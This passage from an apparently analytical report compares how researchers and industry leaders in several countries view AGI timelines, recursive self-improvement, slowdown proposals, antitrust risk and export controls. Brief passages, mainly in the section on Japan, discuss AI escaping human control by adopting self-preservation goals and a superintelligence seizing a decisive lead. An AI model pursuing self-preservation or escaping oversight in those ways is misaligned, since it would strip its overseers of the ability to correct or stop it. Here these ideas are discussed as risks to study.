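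Most interviewees expected automation to begin with a model that is very good at programming, which becomes useful for AI research, takes over parts of projects, and eventually runs whole studies by itself. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes a field, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. By September 2026, as Smith points out, AI had solved a mathematical problem that people had failed to solve for almost a century. This makes the student's doubt harder to sustain, although solving a famous problem is not quite the same as choosing a new direction for research.

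The two groups also differed in what they felt free to discuss. Everyone at a frontier company said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work, and one said the company's leaders raised the subject themselves. A doctoral student said that anyone at a university who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics were afraid of losing their funding. Some academics may therefore be more worried than they sound.

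Interviewees gave two reasons why company researchers might be more confident about AGI than university researchers. The more sceptical ones pointed out that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what AI can do. Others said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. That would widen the gap between the two groups even if nobody changed their mind.

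The interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crossed them. A forecaster said that the more concrete a limit was, the less it matched the danger it was meant to prevent. A company researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Many of the doubters preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research AI was doing.

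The study is much better evidence of how these researchers think than of how many others agree with them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People recruited this way have probably thought about the danger more than most, so 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern in the field. One author devised the categories for the answers, and nobody tested whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

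The group included a professor from China and people with experience of German and British research, so it was not entirely American either. But the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey also suggest that scepticism was common outside the frontier companies.

### A resignation and four plans

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call it fake. He said his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

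Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track" to find one. The 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His statement about Anthropic's plans is better evidence, because he knows what those plans are and had no obvious commercial reason to call them inadequate.

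Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) finds this remark odd from somebody who then published a plan to keep building. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with others, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic would. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

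Over the next few days it became clear that industry leaders disagreed about what to do:

| Leader | Proposal | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Improve models more slowly, but keep training them | Companies need legal permission to coordinate, and democracies must keep their lead over China |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Write a safety case before any training run likely to make models much stronger, and slow or stop if safety falls behind | None, and no waiting for Congress or for rivals |
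| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Spend most computing power on serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement | Each company sets its own pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Run as fast as you can", and pause if a company thinks it has lost control | No new laws |

*为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper, reports the plans of Altman, Zuckerberg and Huang. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) includes Huang's slogan. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go ahead. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman's reason for writing one earlier was that companies' existing safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and missed what could go wrong during development.

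Altman had changed his position since July. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to decide whether to slow AI down. His September promise does not depend on what rivals do, so OpenAI could not cite their actions, the usual excuse, for breaking it. But OpenAI would still judge for itself whether safety was keeping up, and without the outside evaluators nobody else could tell whether it had kept its word.

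Amodei's plan depends more on other people. He thinks democracies should slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He had rejected a pause a month earlier, but the two positions are consistent if he thinks such a freeze would be acceptable though very unlikely.

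### Replies from the sceptics

Zuckerberg argued that the market would make AI safe, because nobody wants an agent that disobeys its user, and any laboratory that neglected alignment would fall behind. This may well work for faults that customers notice, but it works less well when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. Huang, whose company sells the chips that faster development requires, advised pausing once a company has lost control. That assumes the company will notice in time and still be able to stop the system.

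Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against overpriced shares, called the talk of a slowdown self-serving. He argued that language models would never become AGI, so there was nothing to slow down. He also said a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors who were catching up. He described the talk of dangerous power as hype for companies about to sell shares, and said it also gave them an excuse for disappointing growth.

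His point about competitors is the most persuasive, but it holds only if everybody slows down, because a leading company that slowed down alone would help its rivals catch up. The financial motives don't show whether the leaders are sincere, since profit could explain both slowing down and speeding up. Anthropic had agreed to computing deals worth $517 billion in the previous 11 months, which hardly looks like preparation for a slower pace. Yet some observers thought that a slower pace would improve its finances by cutting its spending on computing. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also suspects that spending billions on a race for the largest model may be a poor sales pitch.

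The anonymous interviews from 2025 are better evidence of whether the fear is sincere. Researchers who gain no publicity from expressing fear have little reason to invent it, and most of them named the same danger that Amodei did a year later. Coxon even said that executives played down their fears when they spoke to the press. This evidence shows that many of the companies' staff are really afraid, but not that the companies' plans are good.

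Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and argues that, regardless of anyone's sincerity, an industry competing for customers and investors should not police itself. Amodei partly answered this objection in November by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow the most advanced development. If Congress passed it, the companies would no longer police themselves, although Anthropic would have written the first draft of the rules.

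### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They hoped to represent other subscribers across the country. Their evidence included the four leaders' public statements of 12 September and the July statement in which employees of several companies had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

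American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, but each company can still decide for itself how fast to work. The plaintiffs accepted that any of the four companies could slow down alone, and that all of them could ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They objected to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They also acknowledged the danger, and their lead lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety.

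The statements in reports of the case are weak evidence of an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed an essay, but none of them named a speed, a date or a model they would delay. Amodei had also raised the legal problem himself and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, though. The companies say they cannot slow down alone. The safest way for them to slow down together is for each to promise to slow down if the others do, but that kind of promise is also the most likely to look like an illegal agreement. Altman's unconditional promise carries less legal risk, but it puts OpenAI at a disadvantage if nobody follows. A waiver would solve the problem in the United States, but perhaps not elsewhere. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished such individual exemptions in 2004.

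Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that government help looked unlikely because Trump had described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

### Why people build what they fear

Many people who think AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone still help build it, partly because fear of AGI and the wish to build it come from the same belief. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has reason to fear it and to spend a career on it, while someone who thinks it is impossible has no reason to do either. Companies that aim at AGI therefore attract many people who take its dangers seriously.

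The simplest justification for building AGI is the good it could do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented.

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths. With a little over eight billion people alive, this rough calculation implies that the delay would still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.6%. The benefits are therefore a good reason to build AGI eventually but a poor reason to hurry, as long as the extra time makes it safer, as Amodei expects.

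Slowing down might not make AGI safer if a less careful rival used the extra time to take the lead. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian states, and many researchers apply the same reasoning to other American companies. Suppose a careless company would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe when it built AGI, and a careful one an 8% chance. If the careful company joins the race and wins half the time, the overall chance falls from 15% to 11.5%. But another competitor also gives everyone a reason to rush. If rushing adds more than 3.5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the careful company makes a catastrophe more likely by joining.

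Nobody knows the real numbers, and each company has an incentive to guess that it is the careful one. OpenAI's founders started it to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they were concerned about its direction. Both decisions may have been right, but each added a strong competitor.

Researchers also hope to influence the industry from inside it. Amodei calls his approach a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and others copy its practices to attract staff and customers. The embedded evaluators are his best recent example, because within a day OpenAI promised to match them. However, Altman made that promise only days after Coxon's post, so public alarm, much of it caused by Coxon's departure, may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

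Amodei admits a "real tension" in his strategy. A company has more influence when it is ahead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record has justified the risk, and says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His critics can reply that by 2026 the field was moving faster than ever, with Anthropic at the front.

The outcome then depends on whether AI developers would stop if they had to. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Hubinger's admission is consistent with this, because a problem can be solvable even if nobody is on course to solve it in time. But Amodei does not say what evidence would change his mind, and his company, which is worth more than a trillion dollars, has strong reasons to stay hopeful.

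### China as an argument for speed

The most ambitious American proposal for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its November 2024 annual report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would offer AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and give the project priority for supplies. There was, and still is, little evidence of a matching Chinese government project.

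OpenAI has used the rivalry with China to ask for several kinds of help. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, it warned that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted material, without which, it wrote, the race was "effectively over". In a second submission that October, it called for the country to build 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and America 51. The electricity figures show a real Chinese advantage, but OpenAI would have benefited from all of these measures even without Chinese competitors.

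Anthropic cites the same rivalry to argue for tighter export controls. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Amodei has also rejected the claim that state regulation would give China the lead. In a statement on American leadership in AI, Anthropic defends a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

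In its discussion of two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules. Amodei's September essay connects this argument to slowing down AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

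Suppose America is eight months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 16 months. America has done eight months' worth of work in that time, so it has gained eight months for safety research. If export controls on chips also hold China to three-quarters of its normal speed, China takes 32 months to catch up and America gains 16 months. On this view, export controls give America more time for safety research. But China has good reason to see them as an attempt to hold it back, which makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

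In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that Amodei would need to explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and skilled workers also matter. The deeper problem, for Bauschard, is that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those things, it is not obvious that the country that built it would still control it.

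Trump's argument for speed is simpler because he sees little danger in AI. On 13 September 2026, when reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said that America was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He added that whoever won the race "wins". He called people who warned about AI "very negative forces", although he also favoured "guardrails". The next day he told Huang by telephone that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and Huang agreed. Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China, but he fears the technology. Better evidence of danger could therefore persuade him to give up more of the lead, but it would have less effect on someone who thinks the warnings are a hoax.

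The president's administration does not always act as his remarks suggest. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone. Fear of cyberattacks had already led them to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By November, according to Amodei, a White House accord had recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. But people abroad hear the public remarks more easily than the private doubts. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times in September that Washington was focusing more on containing China and that this could push safety aside.

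## Researchers in Britain, continental Europe and Japan

Governments in Europe and Asia also hear American companies' forecasts about AGI and have to decide whether to believe them. Their own researchers could advise them, but few surveys have asked what those researchers think. The best evidence for Britain is about 400 responses to one international survey, and for Germany it is a questionnaire from a university in Aachen that 77 people filled in. For France and Japan, the evidence comes mostly from a few people who have written or spoken publicly about AGI.

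### Britain

Several of the people best known for warning about AI have British connections but are based abroad or work for a company owned by Google. Geoffrey Hinton, who was born in London and is an emeritus professor in Toronto, comes first on the Center for AI Safety's list of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Stuart Russell, another British signatory, teaches in California. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also signed. They co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London, and Google has owned it since 2014.

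The British government acted early on the warnings, founding its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The staff test advanced models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They also study how to keep AI systems under human control. Another government agency, ARIA, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #11 with David Dalrymple (davidad)* describes the programme's focus as mathematically robust models that people can audit. Under this approach, an AI system would have to prove its plan safe in such a model before anyone let it act.

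All this is good evidence of what British governments have been willing to fund, but weaker evidence of what British researchers think, because people who worry about AI are the most likely to apply for jobs at a safety institute.

The warnings also met organised opposition. In July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a more reassuring open letter, which more than 1,370 people signed (Taylor, 2023). They accepted that superintelligent machines would be a "journey without a return ticket", but did not expect "evil robot overlords" to destroy humanity. The letter cannot show how common this view was in universities, because the signatories included company founders and chief executives as well as academics, and nobody knows how many people declined to sign.

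A better guide is the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. About 410 of the respondents worked in Britain, and their answers did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue. In a group of that size, a gap of much more than five percentage points on a yes-or-no question would probably have stood out, so the results for the whole sample are a reasonable guide to British opinion. According to Tech Brew, four in ten of the whole sample disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Existential risk was the main worry of 3% of the whole sample, which would be about a dozen of the British respondents if the same share applied to them.

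In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who worked on the survey, contrasts its findings with headlines about AI "doomers". The contrast is real, but it is partly between people whose job is to think about AGI and people who use AI to study something else. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Many distrusted the companies, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Hype was the biggest worry for 10% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable, compared with 2% of those who did.

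British researchers probably differ more from the British public than from researchers abroad. In the international sample, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 government survey. Over a third of the public did not expect AI to have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. But when both groups picked AI's likely harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

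### Continental Europe

The most detailed European evidence comes from an Aachen study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Brauner, Glawe and colleagues invited about 450 AI researchers, starting with people they knew, and asked them to forward the invitation. They kept 119 responses, 77 of them from Germany and ten from the Netherlands, and also surveyed 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI would do within ten years, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen").

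| In ten years, AI... | Academic experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| can optimise itself | +58 | +45 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |

These figures are not probabilities. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so an expert average could easily be 20 points off. The experts clearly did not expect AI to destroy humanity within ten years, and clearly expected criminals to misuse it. They were much less certain whether it would become more intelligent than people. Their high score for self-optimisation looks like a forecast of recursive self-improvement, but some may have been thinking of a program that adjusts its own settings.

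Brauner and colleagues also asked how risky each development would be for the respondent personally. The experts gave a risk score of +74 to an AI that knows everything about them and +31 to an AI that destroys humanity. They probably scored the second lower because they did not expect it to happen, not because they thought it would harm them less. Low risk scores in this survey therefore don't show that German researchers would be relaxed about AGI if they thought it was coming.

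No comparable survey seems to exist for France. The best-known French voice on AGI is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He has criticized Dario Amodei's warnings about AGI, according to The Decoder. LeCun thinks machines will eventually match people, but not by making language models larger, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company in Paris that works on world models. His view of Silicon Valley's methods is close to that of Zhu Song-Chun in Beijing, and he formed it during decades of work in America, so it is hard to call it French. Other French specialists, including Siméon Campos, who founded the non-profit SaferAI, take the danger much more seriously.

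### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

European researchers made their best-known objection to Silicon Valley's forecasts in November 2025. In May of that year, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had told a conference on the EU budget that officials once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but that "now we expect this to happen already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out why. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission had relied on statements by Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman.

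On 10 November the group published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the 73 original signatories were in Europe, Britain and North America. They dismissed the executives' remarks as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof", as quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025).

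The Commission did not retract von der Leyen's comment. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, its spokesperson told reporters that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only pointing out that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That is hard to reconcile with her words, unless "approaching" human reasoning means something much less than reaching it.

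The signatories had a good point about sources, because all three executives run companies that gain when governments expect powerful AI soon. The Commission could have consulted the 2023 survey of AI authors, which put high-level machine intelligence in 2047, though that is a much higher standard than human reasoning. But an interested party's forecast can still be right. Language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months before the letter, so von der Leyen's forecast was less far-fetched than her critics suggested, at least in mathematics.

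The letter shows that some European scientists reject the companies' forecasts, but not how many, because it attracted people who agreed with it. The signatories described themselves as experts in AI "and its societal impacts", so not all of them build AI systems. The letter fits with the interview study by Field and colleagues, in which participants with German and British experience were sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

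Shrishak and Birhane, who both work in Ireland, worry that forecasts like this one end up determining how public money is spent. They point to the "AI Continent" plan, in which the European Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

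Few of these critics want AI companies left alone. When opponents attacked the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at the last minute, a group of AI experts urged von der Leyen to defend it. One of them, Catelijne Muller, rejected "the false narrative that regulation stifles innovation", as quoted in ALLAI's *Open Letter*. A European researcher who thinks AGI is hype may therefore support stricter rules than an American who expects it in three years. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, so she has taken both the companies' forecasts and the scientists' warnings seriously at different times.

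### Japan

Japanese people are often supposed to welcome intelligent machines because their comics are full of friendly robots and Shinto tradition finds spirits in objects as well as living things. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested this claim for robots in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), giving 467 people from seven countries a 14-question scale of negative attitudes. The questions covered interacting with robots, their influence on society, and robots that have or provoke emotions. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

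The Americans were the most positive about robots and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and a 2005 paper by Bartneck's group had also found no special fondness for robots among them. The samples are small, averaging 67 people per country, and robot-dog enthusiasts are not typical of any nation. Still, if the Japanese loved robots as much as people say, even this study should have shown some sign of it.

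Neither result reveals much about attitudes to AGI. A robot dog has one body, can do only a few tricks, and has an owner who can switch it off. AGI would be software that could run on thousands of computers at once and do scientific research. Someone who would be nervous standing in front of a robot, the kind of feeling the scale measures, might not object to a program that designs medicines, and an Aibo owner might be terrified of a program that designs its own successor. The participants were also not chosen for any knowledge of AI.

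The evidence on Japanese researchers comes mainly from a small group around Hiroshi Yamakawa, who founded an AI laboratory at the media company Dwango in 2014 and now works at the University of Tokyo. In 2015 he co-founded the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that wants to build human-like AGI. Its researchers divide the brain into parts with different functions, build a machine-learning module for each, and connect the modules roughly as the brain does. Copying the brain's layout greatly reduces the number of designs to consider. In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yamakawa also hoped that such an AI would behave and value things as people do, which would make it easier to communicate with even after it surpassed them. Yi Zeng, in Beijing, has a similar hope for brain-like AI, so the idea is not unique to Japan.

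The initiative planned to develop AGI openly, as a public good. Its members' average estimate for human-level AGI was 2030, far earlier than most surveys of researchers suggested in 2017. The Embassy of Japan in Bulgaria's *The Future of AI* gives the same year as the initiative's target for completing its own AGI. Yamakawa expected recursive self-improvement to follow immediately, because AGI could supply large numbers of AI researchers that worked around the clock.

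He worried about where this would lead. He compared early humanity to people with bamboo spears in a large field, who could hardly wipe each other out, and a technologically advanced humanity to people in a small room full of bombs. Ten people in that room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He thought it was not at all too early to work on safety, and wanted methods for calculating the existential risk from AGI. When asked about Japanese attitudes, he first said that people everywhere had more in common than not, then mentioned the spirits and the cartoon robots. He added, as a very personal view, that intelligence, rather than the human race itself, might be what ought to survive.

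In his later work, Yamakawa expects people to lose control of AI. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he warns that advanced AI could escape human control by adopting goals such as self-preservation, which help with almost any other goal. He then proposes a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", that under certain conditions advanced AI might come to hold benevolent values. In January 2026 he launched a group devoted to "intelligence symbiosis", in which people and AI systems would protect each other's well-being. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026), he writes that the time when humanity could control AI as a mere tool is passing. His friendliness towards AI is therefore partly a plan for what to do if control fails, and it depends on an unconfirmed hypothesis.

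The new group belongs to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that Koichi Takahashi chairs. Takahashi, a biologist and AI researcher at the RIKEN institute, is more doubtful about a sudden intelligence explosion. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a translation of a 2018 paper, he describes four possible futures:

- One superintelligence gains an advantage that no opponent can overcome.
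- Such an advantage is possible, but treaties or rivalry prevent it.
- Technical limits stop any system from getting that far ahead, and many AI systems depend on each other and on people, so that nobody can shut them down.
- AI never learns to act without human instructions.

Takahashi thinks the first future requires an enormous lead, because prediction quickly gets harder the further ahead a system looks. If predicting one more step doubles the computing needed, a system with 1,000 times its rival's computing power can predict only about ten steps further. Better hardware also requires physical experiments, which take time. But he allows that a system could, by luck, get briefly ahead and use that time to make its lead permanent. If he is right, coming second by a few months is usually survivable, but no government could be sure of surviving it.

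In his June 2024 talk *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi also described how unusual his group's concerns were in Japan. He said the country had paid relatively little attention to AI's long-term risks and had few alignment researchers. Public discussion was about copyright, privacy, bias and fake news. ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace and was preparing what it called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. The shortage of alignment researchers could mean that Japanese scientists welcome AGI, don't expect it, or are busy with other things. Without a survey of these scientists, the claim that they welcome AGI remains unproven. The few who have written most about it are worried as well as hopeful.

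### What countries behind the leaders can do

Countries that are unlikely to build AGI first can still affect a race to build it, partly through the people they train. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 29% of the researchers lived in the European Union, a larger share than worked in the United States. Much of what they publish is available to companies in both San Francisco and Hangzhou. Hassabis and his colleagues in London build frontier models for an American company, so British researchers are already taking part in the race, though the British government has little influence over its speed.

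Some governments have more direct power because their companies make chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential tools and materials. Amodei asks Washington to keep chipmaking equipment from China, but this also requires the agreement of the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both tightened their export rules in 2023 under American pressure. They could in principle slow the United States too, because the Taiwanese factories that make America's AI chips use the same machines, but they would lose valuable sales and anger a country that helps to defend them. Their power over equipment is therefore much more likely to lengthen an American lead than to slow both sides.

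Coalitions can include both sides but have little force. The French Center for AI Safety helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, which asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its individual signatories include the heads of SaferAI and of two London organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, as well as Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu. Zhipu still went on to earmark most of a funding round for recursive self-improvement. The EU has more power, because companies must follow its rules to sell AI to its 450 million people. Its code of practice calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control of them.

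Smaller powers can also host talks that would be awkward in Washington or Beijing. In June 2024, OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024) brought Bengio, Russell and Zeng, all by video link, into a session in Yokohama with Takahashi and the computer scientist Satoshi Kurihara. An academic forum cannot commit anyone to anything, but it lets Japanese researchers hear from Chinese and Western scientists who take the danger seriously.

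Finally, a country can start its own project. In July 2024 von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI", after a group of scientists nominated by Europe's academies had advised the Commission to found a European institute for AI in science (acatech, 2024). The result is RAISE, which Science|Business describes as spread across Europe rather than based in one place like the original CERN. It is meant to help scientists use AI, and the Council of the EU connects AI in science with "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. A network like this puts little pressure on American or Chinese companies. A European attempt to build AGI first would put much more pressure on them and give each another rival to cite as a reason for speed. Safety research is less likely to have that effect. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes model-testing software that anyone can use, including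 the Chinese companies that hope to borrow their safety methods from abroad.

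## Explanations for the differences between countries

The table below compares the evidence from each country. The first two rows, from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, group researchers by where they took their first degree, and the other rows group people by where they work.

| Community | Expected date | Overall hope | Perceived risk | Support for slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia | HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest | Median 15% for an extremely good outcome | Median 10% for extinction or similar | No good data |
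| Studied in North America | No separate date for 2023 | Median 10% for an extremely good outcome | Median 5% for extinction or similar | No good data |
| Survey volunteers in China, some of them AI researchers | Strong AI by 2050 (most popular answer, 2021) | 77% for developing it | 68% saw an existential risk | 33% for a pause, 31% against (2023) |
| Heads of Chinese AI companies | No good data | High in public | Seldom mentioned in public | No good data |
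| Other staff of Chinese AI companies | No good data | No good data | No good data | No good data |
| Staff of American frontier companies | Often soon, in interviews | No good data | Often serious, in interviews | Many signed the July 2026 statement |
| American academics | Often later, in interviews | No good data | Mixed, in interviews | No good data |
| Britain | No good data | About 54% saw more benefits than risks | About 3% named existential risk as their main worry | About 40% against developing AI as fast as possible |
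| Germany and its neighbours | Divided on whether AI will surpass people within ten years | No comparable figure | Did not expect AI to destroy humanity within ten years | No good data |
| Japan | 2030 (one small group, 2017) | No good data | No good data | No good data |

The British figures are those of the 2024 international survey, because British answers did not differ substantially from the rest.

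Both the international surveys and the Chinese one found researchers who expected more good than harm from AI but still took the possibility of a catastrophe seriously. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% thought the alignment problem was very important or among the most important in the field. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders and found some in both countries who were worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI systems escaping human control.

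The communities differ more clearly over when and how AGI will come. People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, and interviewees with contacts in China, Germany and Britain described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. There is no good evidence that researchers in one country consider AI much more dangerous than researchers in another do.

Some of these gaps may have little to do with nationality, since the rows for Britain and for American company staff differ by employer as well as by country.

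### Chips and robots

Qian thinks researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving through whatever their country has plenty of. American companies have chips, so they expect software that rapidly improves itself. Chinese companies have fewer chips but many factories nearby, and many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body. If computing power decided everything, a Chinese laboratory would have to accept that it would probably lose. If data from robots matters more, China could overtake America, and a slower timetable would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

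If Qian is right, beliefs should change when supplies do, so a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco should take a software explosion more seriously. Japan, which makes many robots, should favour the physical route, but its best-known AGI group, around Hiroshi Yamakawa, chose to copy the layout of the brain in software.

Some evidence counts against the explanation that a shortage of chips led Chinese researchers to embodied AI and world models. Zhang Bo began studying embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before America restricted sales of AI chips. DeepSeek has also been short of chips, yet its founder says that world models are irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. In America, where chips are plentiful, Google DeepMind is building world models, and Yann LeCun criticised the reliance on language models while he worked at Meta.

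A shortage of chips can still affect a research community without changing anyone's mind. A laboratory director with ten proposals and few chips will probably fund the ones that need the least computing. The researchers who proposed them will then publish more, train more students and get more invitations to advise the government. This would make embodied AI prominent in China even if the average Chinese researcher had no strong opinion about it.

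### Knowledge of the safety literature

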